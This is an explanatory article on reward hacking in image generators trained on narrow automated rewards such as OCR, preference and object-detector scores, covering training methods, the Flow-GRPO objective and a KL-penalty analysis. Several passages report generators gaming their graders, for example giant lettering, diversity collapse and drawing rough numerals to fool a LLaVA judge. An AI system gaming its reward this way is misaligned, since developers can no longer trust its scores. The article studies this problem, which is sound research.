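# Reward hacking and distortion when narrow automated rewards guide image generators

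## What is an automated reward for an image generator, and what is reward hacking?

An image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which produces the base model. Many then train it further to raise an automated reward, which is a number that a program gives each picture. The program may check whether the lettering is legible, whether a hand has a normal shape, or how closely the picture resembles a reference image. Reward hacking occurs when training raises this number without improving the quality its designers had in mind.

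GLM-Image, an open-weights generator from the Chinese company Z.ai, learned from all of these kinds of reward. One part plans the layout and another, the decoder, fills in the detail. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, a news article on the release, Z.ai trained the decoder on three scores. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which reads the text in an image, scored how legible the lettering was. A hand-correctness model scored the anatomy of hands. LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to measure how different two images look, scored closeness to reference images. According to the official model card, Hugging Face's *GLM Image*, the decoder's feedback was aimed at detail fidelity and text accuracy.

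### From noise to picture

Diffusion models and the closely related flow models make images by removing noise. In training, a program blends a real image with random noise, and the network learns to undo the blending. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe the flow version, which is simpler to write down. The blend is (1 − t) × noise + t × image, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image). For each blend, the network estimates the direction from noise to image, which is image minus noise, and training penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the true direction.

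To make a new picture, the generator starts from fresh noise at t = 0, computes a direction, takes a short step along it, and repeats. Fast samplers need perhaps 25 to 100 steps, while the original diffusion method used about 1,000. Early steps settle the overall structure and late ones refine the detail. A text encoder, which is a language network, turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The generator receives these numbers at every step, so the direction leans towards images with captions like the prompt. Changing the random seed changes the starting noise and usually the picture.

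All of this training is imitation. The squared error covers the whole image and has no separate term for spelling or the number of fingers.

### Why imitation leaves misspelled signs and malformed hands

Part of the spelling problem lies in the text encoder. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the well-known generators of the time used encoders that split text into word pieces. A common word becomes a single number, so its letters are missing from the input. In a spelling test, the largest T5 encoder, which Google's Imagen generator used, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly, against 98% for ByT5, an encoder that reads raw characters. Generators with character-level input also rendered text in images much better. Developers have since adopted this approach, and GLM-Image uses a character-level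 encoder in the same family as ByT5. Even so, its average word accuracy on one English text-rendering benchmark is about 91%.

Even with a better encoder, a generator can draw each letter well and still produce nonsense. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, using artificial images of four handwritten digits in which the top pair always had the same sum as the bottom pair. A standard convolutional network learned to draw clean digits, but only about 21% of its images obeyed the rule. A transformer reached about 90%, almost entirely by reproducing combinations from its training set. Valid new combinations made up less than 0.5% of either network's output. Measurements inside the networks showed that, while they were breaking the rule, they computed each digit mostly from its own corner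 of the image, which may explain the failure. These were small models without prompts, so the result explains a tendency but does not predict how often a commercial generator misspells.

Hands seem to go wrong for a related reason. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived equations that predict the individual images small convolutional generators will produce. In these models, each patch depends only on its neighbourhood, and late in the process the neighbourhoods are too small to keep the number of limbs consistent across the picture. The theory fits less well for networks with attention layers, which link distant regions and are present in large generators. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, offer a different explanation, in which the network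 learns a smooth approximation to data that fall into separate clusters and so sometimes produces blends that lie between them. Both explanations may be right.

It is easier to establish how often image generators draw the wrong number of fingers than why they do it. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. Depending on the sampler, about 11% to 16% of the generated images still showed a wrong number, excluding hands too deformed to count. The problem did not show up in the usual quality measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. When one fast sampler used 100 steps instead of 25, the distance improved from 29.9 to 25.2, but the share of wrong finger counts rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. Finger counts therefore seem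 to need measuring directly.

### Why programs do the scoring

People can count fingers and read signs in pictures, but training on rewards produces too many pictures for them to score. Each round of training generates images, scores them and adjusts the network so that high-scoring images become more likely. *Lance* (2026), a paper on a combined image and language model, describes a stage with 20,000 prompts in which OCR software supplied the reward. If such a run drew eight images per prompt, a single pass would yield 160,000 pictures, and each would need a score before the next adjustment. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues mentions an industrial project that used over a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, or about one evaluation for every hundred GPU hours. At that rate, people can check results, but they cannot score the images for every update.

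Developers therefore replace the judge with a program. Some programs are reward models, trained networks that output the score directly. Others apply a rule to a trained network's output, as OCR rewards do. The OCR reward in *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) counts how often each unit of text occurs in the requested wording and in the OCR output. It adds up the smaller count for each unit and divides by the sum of the larger counts. If the units are words, the prompt asks for "FRESH BREAD", and the software reads "FRESH FRESH BREAD", the score is 2/3. An image that reads "BREAD FRESH" would get full marks because the formula ignores order.

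### Narrow rewards and preference rewards

A narrow reward measures one feature. Examples include OCR scores, similarity measures such as LPIPS, object detectors that look for the things a prompt names, and artifact detectors. Artifact detectors look for structural artifacts, which are visible errors of form such as an extra limb, a fused object or a malformed letter. A preference reward is a model trained on human choices between images, and its score represents overall appeal. Developers often want both kinds of reward. *SenseNova-U1.5* added its OCR score because preference rewards alone allowed attractive pictures with missing, duplicated or malformed text.

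The boundary differs from the one between rules and networks. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), a paper on a faster way to train on rewards, lists OCR and the object test GenEval as "rule-based" and the preference scores as "model-based". But GenEval applies its rule to the output of an object detector, which is a trained network and makes mistakes.

Studies often use the same few measures, sometimes as rewards and sometimes as held-out metrics, which measure quality but are not used in training and can therefore reveal damage. The descriptions below mostly follow *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026).

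| Measure | What it rates | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Human preference | Adapts CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to data on human preferences |
| HPS (v2) | Human preference | Also adapts CLIP, using a different preference dataset; later versions include v2.1 and v3 |
| ImageReward | Human preference | Builds on BLIP, another image-and-text network, and relates parts of the image to parts of the prompt |
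| UnifiedReward | Quality and match with the prompt together | Uses a language model that accepts images and outputs a score |
| Aesthetic Score | Visual appeal | Runs a small network on CLIP's description of the image |
| DeQA | Image quality | Reads the score off the probabilities that a language model gives to particular answer words |
| GenEval | Objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt asks for | Applies rules to the output of an object detector |

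Aesthetic Score and DeQA do not fit neatly into either group. They rate the picture as a whole, like a preference reward, but do not predict which of two images a person would choose for a given prompt.

### Reward hacking and two problems that resemble it

Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where training on an imperfect stand-in makes performance worse on the true objective. Nobody can compute the true objective, so *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses a definition that can be tested, in which scores rise but people judge the images to be worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a formal definition that also requires an actual decline. For narrow rewards, it is more useful to define reward hacking slightly more widely, as a rise in the reward while the quality it should stand for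 stays level or falls. This wider definition includes a text score that climbs for a thousand steps without making any sign easier to read.

Suppose a bakery wants a picture of its shopfront with a painted sign that says "FRESH BREAD", and the developer rewards the generator when OCR software reads those words in the image.

Suppose first that the generator paints the words in a curly script. Any customer could read it, but the software returns "FRESH BREAO" and the score drops. This is a misjudgement, because the reward is wrong about a good picture, and the error exists before any training. Misjudgements in favour of bad pictures are also common. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean picture with one that had structural artifacts. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did so in only 84.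 ImageReward did best among the existing rewards, with 133. An object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, which is understandable, since a deformed chair still registers as a chair.

Now suppose that training continues, and the generator begins to produce strokes that the software reads as "FRESH BREAD" but a passer-by sees as a smudge. The score has risen without any improvement in legibility. This exploitation is reward hacking as defined above, although the term does not imply that the generator intends it. Training makes high-scoring pictures more frequent, whatever the reason for the high score, so an occasional error in favour of bad pictures can become common.

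Finally, suppose the sign legibly says "FRESH BREAD", but the shopfront around it has become flat and dull. This is an unmeasured loss, because the OCR score is accurate but doesn't measure how the rest of the picture looks. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which training Stable Diffusion 3 on an OCR reward improved the match with the requested text but made the pictures less attractive. Automatic measures show the same pattern. In *DiffusionNFT*, training a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only on OCR raised its OCR score from 0.59 to 0.96, while its ImageReward score fell from 0.85 to 0.31.

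The distinction matters because the repairs differ. More accurate OCR software would judge the curly script correctly and stop rewarding the smudge. It would not fix the dull shopfront, because even perfect OCR doesn't assess the rest of the picture. The literature often uses "reward hacking" for both exploitation and unmeasured loss. Hong and colleagues, for instance, count a fall in other quality scores as a direct sign of it. A fall in a held-out metric can come from either, so telling them apart also requires checking whether the rewarded feature itself improved.

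In borderline cases, whether a distortion counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted the score to represent, and researchers do not always state this. Wang and colleagues, for example, report generators that satisfy text rewards by laying gigantic lettering over the image. If the reward was meant to represent legible text, the generator succeeded, and the damage to the image is a loss the reward did not measure. If it was meant to represent a believable sign in a scene, the generator exploited the reward.

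### Two meanings of "distortion"

In everyday use, "distortion" means visible warping or loss of quality, such as the bent tennis rackets that Hong and colleagues found after training on several different rewards. Engineers who restore or compress images use the word for a measured difference from a reference image. Both senses appear in work on rewards, occasionally within one paper, so from here on "distortion" means only visible warping or loss of quality, and "reference error" means the measured difference.

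Reference error does not always match the distortion a viewer sees. If a generator reproduces the bakery photograph sharply but a few pixels to the left, a pixel-by-pixel comparison gives a large reference error, even though a viewer sees no distortion. A slightly blurred copy in the right place may have a smaller reference error but look worse.

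## How does a score change what the generator draws?

Training on a reward changes the generator's weights, the numbers inside its network. Methods differ mainly in which information from the reward they use. Some use its gradient, some use only a ranking of images, and policy-gradient methods such as Flow-GRPO use only the score. The choice of method determines which narrow rewards a developer can train on and how fast the generator's scores on them rise.

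### Sending the reward's gradient into the generator

Many rewards are neural networks, so a program can calculate how the score would change if any pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These rates of change make up the gradient. Backpropagation continues the calculation back through the steps that produced the picture to find how each of the generator's weights affects the score. Training then changes each weight a little in the direction that raises the score.

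Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced a method of this kind, ReFL, that uses their preference reward. The generator runs most of its 40 denoising steps without recording gradients. At a randomly chosen step among roughly the last ten, it guesses the finished picture in one step, ImageReward scores the guess, and the gradient passes back through that step alone. ReFL uses late steps because guesses before step 15 all scored poorly, and the scores distinguished good pictures from bad ones only after about step 30. To limit overfitting, ReFL alternates these updates with ordinary training on captioned images.

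In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) sent the gradient back through all 50 steps of the generation process. Their method, DRaFT, worked, but gradients can grow out of control over so many steps. Using only the last few steps took less computation and made training more effective, and using a single step was the most computationally efficient. By contrast, Xu and colleagues had found that training on the last step alone was very unstable. The two set-ups differ in several ways. For example, DRaFT leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, a technique known as LoRA. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished picture several times and sums the resulting gradients. With two noisy copies, it learned about twice as fast as the single-step version.

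Gradients carry a lot of information, and DRaFT, which uses them, raised the Aesthetic Score more than 200 times faster than an earlier method that used only the score itself. It also exploited the reward's weaknesses quickly. On 45 prompts that each named a common animal, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues count this loss of variety, called diversity collapse, as reward hacking.

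Many narrow rewards can't guide the generator through gradients, because the score has to change smoothly with the pixels. LPIPS does, but a typical OCR reward relies on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. This is a whole number, and brightening one pixel usually leaves it unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. Object counts have the same problem.

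### Learning from ranked images

A ranking avoids this difficulty, since any score can put two pictures in order. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models. DPO learns directly from pairs of a preferred and a rejected image. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the older procedure it replaces involves training a reward model, running several large networks, and an unstable stage of reinforcement learning that needs new samples for every update.

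*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the calculation for diffusion models, which uses the ordinary denoising error. The program adds noise to both images and measures how well the network being trained and a frozen copy of the starting model each remove it. Let e(w) be the trained network's error on the preferred image minus the frozen copy's error on it, and e(l) the same difference for the rejected image. The loss is −log S(−c × (e(w) − e(l))), where c is a positive constant and S is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by reducing the network's error on the preferred image relative to its error on the rejected one.

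Because the loss depends on relative error, it can fall even when the network gets worse at both images. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 0.20 on both images. If training changes the errors to 0.18 on the preferred image and 0.21 on the rejected one, then e(w) − e(l) is −0.03 and the loss falls. If the errors instead become 0.22 and 0.26, the difference is −0.04 and the loss falls further.

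Either human judges or a program can supply the preference pairs. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which the highest-scoring image in a group was the preferred one and the lowest-scoring was the rejected one. Errors in the reward then carry over into the ranking. The version that regularly drew new images from the current generator did better than the one that kept using the base model's images, and was second only to Flow-GRPO itself. Imitating the best image of each group also helped, but less. *GDRO* (2026) is another group-based alternative to Flow-GRPO.

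### Using only the number

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that a diffusion model can learn from a reward it has no other information about. One of their rewards was the image's JPEG file size, which is easy to compute but rarely appears in captions, so users can't reliably prompt for it.

DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator draws a slightly cleaner picture based on the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. Only the final picture receives a reward. The sampler adds a little random noise at every step, so the program can calculate the probability of each decision exactly. DDPO then uses a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, to change the generator's weights so that steps leading to high scores become more probable. The reward can be a neural network,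 a spelling check or a file size.

A drawback of DDPO is that each picture yields one number instead of a gradient for every pixel. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, also report that DDPO becomes unstable with large prompt collections. They trained Stable Diffusion on the preference reward HPS v2.1 by several methods. The score rose from 0.239 to 0.241 with DPO, 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.365 with their own DanceGRPO. These figures measure only how well each method raises the reward used in training.

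### Flow-GRPO step by step

Flow-GRPO brought policy gradients to flow models, which most recent generators use. According to the GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues, it has led to more than 200 papers. Like DDPO, it treats denoising as a series of decisions. But a flow model's usual sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the whole picture. Without randomness in the denoising steps, there are no alternatives to explore and no useful probabilities to raise or lower.

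Flow-GRPO therefore makes the sampler random. With t again running from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), let x be the current picture and u the direction that the network computes. The ordinary sampler moves to x + u × Δt, where Δt is the length of the step. The random one moves to

x + [u − σ² / (2(1 − t)) × (x − t × u)] × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε

where ε is fresh random noise and σ sets its strength. The expression x − t × u looks obscure but has a simple meaning. Since x is a blend of noise and image, and u is image minus noise, it equals the network's estimate of the noise still in the picture. The formula thus removes a little extra old noise to make room for the new. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, the pictures at every stage keep the same overall distribution as before. The strength σ equals a × √((1 − t)/t), with a set to 0.7, so the randomness is greatest early on and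 fades as the picture nears completion. With a at 0.1 the generator explored too little and learned slowly, and with far too much noise the pictures deteriorated until they earned no reward.

In practice, Flow-GRPO saves time by making its training pictures in 10 larger steps instead of the usual 40, which causes colour drift and blurred detail. Training ran more than four times faster and still reached the same reward. Liu and colleagues argue that this works because the method only compares pictures with one another, and the shortcut affects all of them.

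The comparison takes place within a group of 24 pictures for one prompt. The reward r of each picture becomes an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here the mean and the standard deviation (std) are those of the group. A picture has a positive advantage if it scored above the group mean. Older policy-gradient methods often train a second network to estimate the expected score. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) explains that the group average makes that network unnecessary.

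Every denoising step of a picture receives the same advantage. If the bakery's sign has a wrong letter, the early steps that settled the shape of the shopfront are penalized as much as the late steps that drew the letter. Many of the follow-up papers in the GRPO survey try to assign credit more precisely.

For each step, the program then calculates a ratio ρ, the step's probability under the generator being updated divided by its probability under the generator that made the picture. Training maximises the average of

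min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

In this formula, ε is a small fixed limit, unrelated to the random noise above, and "clip" keeps the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If a picture has a positive advantage, making its steps more probable raises the objective only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, making the steps less probable raises the objective only until ρ falls to 1 − ε. The released configuration sets ε to 0.0001.

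The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from the base model's. Because each random step follows a bell curve of fixed width, the penalty reduces to the squared difference between the directions that the two networks compute, multiplied by a known factor. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.04 for the text and GenEval rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. Clipping limits how fast the generator changes by comparing it with a recent version of itself, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits this total change because it always compares the generator with the base model.

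This method raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. DanceGRPO, which appeared at about the same time, uses the same advantage and a similar random sampler, and also works for diffusion models. It starts all the pictures in a group from the same noise because separate starting noise led to reward hacking in video generation. Xue and colleagues also leave out the KL penalty by default because they saw little difference without it, whereas in the Flow-GRPO experiments dropping it damaged image quality or variety.

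### How small differences become large pushes

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect that matters for narrow rewards. Flow-GRPO's text reward is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0. The released version ignores spaces, so "FRESH BREAD" has ten letters and each wrong letter lowers the reward by 0.1. Suppose the four pictures in one group have at most two wrong letters each, while those in another group range from perfect to illegible.

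| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect group | 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.071 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Widely spread group | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.354 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The advantages are identical. Training pushes as hard against a sign with two wrong letters as against one with no legible letter at all.

The same arithmetic magnifies errors in the reward. If three signs score 1.0 and the readable curly one scores 0.9 because the software misreads one letter, the curly sign receives an advantage of −1.73 and the others receive +0.58 each. Training then steers the generator away from curly scripts. Such cases should become more common as training succeeds, because most signs will be nearly right and much of the remaining difference in scores may come from the software's mistakes.

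Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking with preference rewards, which often give similar pictures almost the same score. In their experiments, training on HPS v2 led to oversaturated colours and training on UnifiedReward to unnaturally dark pictures. They reduced the damage by having a model compare the pictures in pairs and using each picture's share of wins as its reward. This does not prove that the division was at fault, because small differences still produce large advantages under the new method. Four pictures in a clear order receive win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 however close they are in quality. Part of the benefit may come from more reliable judgements.

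A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean without the division, which *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proposes for image generators. In a language-model experiment, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that leaving out the division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. That paper considers the division reasonable when answers simply pass or fail, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it, arguing that it adapts the size of the update to each prompt.

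The published formula also differs from the released Flow-GRPO configuration, which subtracts the mean of each prompt's group but divides by the standard deviation across all prompts in the batch. If the two groups in the table were the whole batch, this common standard deviation would be 0.324. The advantages would be about ±0.31 in the nearly perfect group and ±1.54 in the other, which preserves the fivefold difference in the spread of their scores. This protection weakens when nearly every group scores close to the maximum, because the common standard deviation shrinks too.

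### What does the training add?

A higher score after training can mean that the generator draws things it could not draw before, or that it more often draws things it already managed occasionally. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, distinguished these effects in a study of the released Flow-GRPO models from November 2026.

Zhang and Liu measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k pictures for a prompt is correct. They estimated it from n pictures as the share of all possible selections of k pictures that contain at least one correct picture. With 2 correct pictures out of 32, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 44%. They drew 32 pictures for each of 553 GenEval prompts, none of which appears in the training set, and gave the base model and the trained model the same random seeds. A picture counted as correct only if it contained exactly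 the requested objects in the requested number, colour and arrangement. For text, they used 200 further prompts and a separate model trained on the OCR reward.

| Skill | Correct pictures, before → after | Prompts solved at least once in 32 tries, before → after | Base-model tries worth one picture after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% → 95% | 99% → 99% | 10 |
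| Counting | 55% → 94% | 99% → 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% → 89% | 96% → 97% | 5 |
| Colours bound to the right objects | 37% → 79% | 90% → 98% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16% → 94% | 69% → 100% | more than 128 |
| Text rendering | 19% → 64% | 79% → 97% | 12 |

For the first four skills, the base model could already solve 347 of the 353 prompts if given enough tries, and training made success more frequent. Zhang and Liu call this "sharpening". But with only six prompts left unsolved, there was little room to detect a new ability. Across all the GenEval skills except spatial relations, drawing eight pictures from the base model and keeping the one the object detector scores highest recovers about 90% of the improvement without any training.

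The results were different for spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". Training raised the share of correct pictures from 16% to 94%, and even with 128 tries, the base model did not match the trained model's success rate with one. On 31 prompts, the base model failed all 32 tries, but the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. The main obstacle was arranging the objects. With more samples, the base model drew both objects in 28% of its pictures for these prompts, but only 5% of those pictures had the right arrangement. Zhang and Liu call this change "unlocking".

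Training can teach the generator an arrangement that none of the pictures for a prompt shows. At a success rate of 2%, about 62% of groups of 24 pictures would contain no correct arrangement. The generator cannot search more widely, because the strength of the random noise is fixed and the network controls only the direction of each step. Zhang and Liu attribute the learning to the weights that all prompts share. If the base model generally responds too weakly to words like "left" and "above", then learning from a success on one prompt corrects a fault that also affects many others. They tested predictions of this account but did not directly measure whether the updates for different prompts point the same way.

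Smaller training runs by the same researchers partly supported this. In a run on spatial relations alone, training on the first 26,000 pictures produced only sharpening. Between 44,000 and 78,000 pictures, the model began to solve prompts that the base model had never solved, starting sooner with objects that had appeared in training than with unfamiliar ones. By 78,000 pictures, it succeeded on these prompts 45% of the time when both objects were familiar and 13% when at least one was not. Each run used only one training seed, so the exact timing may not hold in other runs. Still, sharpening came before the new successes, which suggests that an early rise in reward is poor evidence of a new skill.

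Text rendering showed a mixture of both effects. The average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.92, but the share of pictures in which the software read the requested text without error rose only from 19% to 64%. The reward is higher than this share because it gives partial credit, so a ten-letter sign with one wrong letter still scores 0.9. For strings of 17 or more characters, the share of correct signs after training was 51%. Some of the improvement was new. The base model never correctly rendered 42 of the 200 strings in 32 tries, and the trained model rendered 37 of those at least once. Even the count of error-free pictures ignores extra lettering, because a picture gets full marks if the requested string appears anywhere in the text the software reads.

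These results depend on the same programs that supplied the rewards, and no people checked the pictures. For the prompt "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy, which the object detector labels "teddy bear" and counts as a failure. The model trained with the KL penalty kept drawing the toy and failed all 32 times, while the model trained without it drew an animal and passed all 32 times. However, the pictures from the model trained without the penalty had all acquired the same pale background.

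Training also made the pictures for each prompt more alike. Zhang and Liu compared eight pictures per prompt using the internal features of an image-recognition network, and the average distance between them fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The distance also fell among correct pictures alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the loss of variety was not just a result of fewer failures, which tend to be varied. The trained model often solved a spatial prompt by placing the two objects apart on a plain background, in nearly the same composition for every seed.

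## Why can a narrow reward be exploited?

An object detector scores a cup on a bare background the same as a cup in a furnished kitchen, so a reward based on it does not favor images that keep the kitchen. Theorists call such a score a proxy because it stands in for the true goal. A short calculation shows how far training can raise the proxy while making the images worse by the true goal.

### When can the proxy and the goal disagree?

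*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy is a way of behaving, here a generator with particular weights, and its value is the average reward it earns. A proxy is hackable if one policy can have a higher value than another on the proxy but a lower value on the true goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy value can never lower the true value.

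Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out only if together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. Narrow rewards such as OCR scores rarely meet this condition.

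Chance makes the condition much stricter. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. It is worth 1.9 to the owner but earns only 0.9 from the two-room reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, is worth 1 and earns 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Image generators always involve chance, since they start from random noise. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can involve chance, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true goal does. Considering only policies with nearly the best possible score does not remove this requirement.

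This theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Their definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as an excellent picture that scores badly but that training is unlikely to find.

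In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too restrictive. They start instead from a proxy that correlates with the true goal under the original policy, which for an image generator is the base model. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises this proxy does worse on the true goal than the original policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition formally.

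The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. The law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in training. At first, high scores correlate with real quality. With strong training, the generator then produces outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features can dominate their scores.

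### Where does training under a KL penalty lead?

For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the base model draws image x, p(x) the probability after training, r(x) the reward, and b the weight of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

Σ p(x) × r(x) − b × Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / p₀(x))

where the sums run over all possible images. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

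p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(x) = b × log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + b × log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

b × log Z − b × Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / p\*(x))

The first term does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible result of training is therefore p\*, in which each image's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/b). *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain reward hacking in image generators.

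Suppose 90% of the base model's pictures for a bakery prompt are detailed scenes with an OCR score of 0.7. The other 10% are plain scenes with giant lettering, which score 1.0. The difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of a plain scene by exp(0.3/b).

| Penalty weight b | Odds of a plain scene multiplied by | Share of plain scenes | Average OCR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10% | 0.73 |
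| 0.3 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 69% | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 98% | 0.99 |

Plain scenes take over because they score higher, even though nobody asked for them. This can happen even if the OCR software never makes a mistake that favours a bad picture. These values of b are not comparable with the β of Flow-GRPO, because Flow-GRPO trains on advantages instead of raw scores.

Even a very rare trick can come to dominate a generator's output. If one picture in a million scored 1.0 and all the others 0.7, then with a penalty weight of 0.02, that one picture would make up about 77% of the output at the optimum. The formula gives this optimum but not how quickly a generator approaches it. Actual training might never get there, because a policy-gradient method learns only from pictures the generator has produced, and developers usually stop earlier.

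A slightly more complex example shows Goodhart's law. Half of the base model's pictures now have illegible signs and score 0.2 on both OCR and true quality. Another 49% show a legible sign in a good scene and score 0.9 on both. The last 1% have giant lettering, with an OCR score of 1.0 but a true quality of 0.1.

| Penalty weight b | Average OCR score | Average quality | Share with giant lettering |
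|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 75% |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces illegible signs with good ones, so score and quality rise together. As the penalty weakens, the illegible signs disappear, and training can then raise the score only by replacing good scenes with giant lettering. A developer who checked quality only at the beginning would conclude that the reward was sound.

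### Qualities the reward does not measure

The same formula shows when an unmeasured quality will decline. Under a strong penalty, the quality's average changes by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by b. The average falls if the base model's high-scoring pictures tend to have less of the quality, and rises if they tend to have more.

In the clearest documented case, the reward was based on file size, which can be measured exactly. When Black and colleagues rewarded small JPEG files, the generator removed the backgrounds and smoothed what remained. The files did get smaller, and the images got worse only in ways that file size doesn't measure.

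In a more practical case, OCR training lowered preference scores, and it can also harm other skills. When He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on OCR for 600 steps without a KL penalty, its GenEval score, which measures how well it draws the requested objects, fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Sample pictures also showed noise and blurred backgrounds.

A reward that scores one picture at a time cannot measure qualities of a whole set of pictures, such as the balance of skin tones across portraits. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, a study from Pinterest, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward and measured this balance in its pictures of people. Their measure, which is 0 when four categories of skin tone are equally common, worsened from 0.567 to 0.659.

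### Errors the reward cannot see or misreads

If a detector gives an intact chair and a deformed one the same score, the formula leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the blind spot alone does not push the model towards deformed chairs. Real training is less exact than the formula. An update that improves lettering also alters weights used to draw chairs, and a reward that cannot detect the resulting damage will not correct it. Wang and colleagues give an example from three-dimensional generation, where the reward judges flat images and the generated objects can have several front faces, an error known as the Janus problem.

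Misreading is worse because it can give the wrong picture a higher score. Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to judge whether pictures matched their prompts. LLaVA described each picture, and a second program scored how close the description was in meaning to the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to fool LLaVA by drawing "text loosely resembling the correct number" instead.

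Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which writing inside a picture misleads a network about what the picture shows. A rough numeral is probably easier to draw than the right number of animals, and it had the same effect on LLaVA's description. Black and colleagues mention the case only briefly on their project page and don't say how often it happened.

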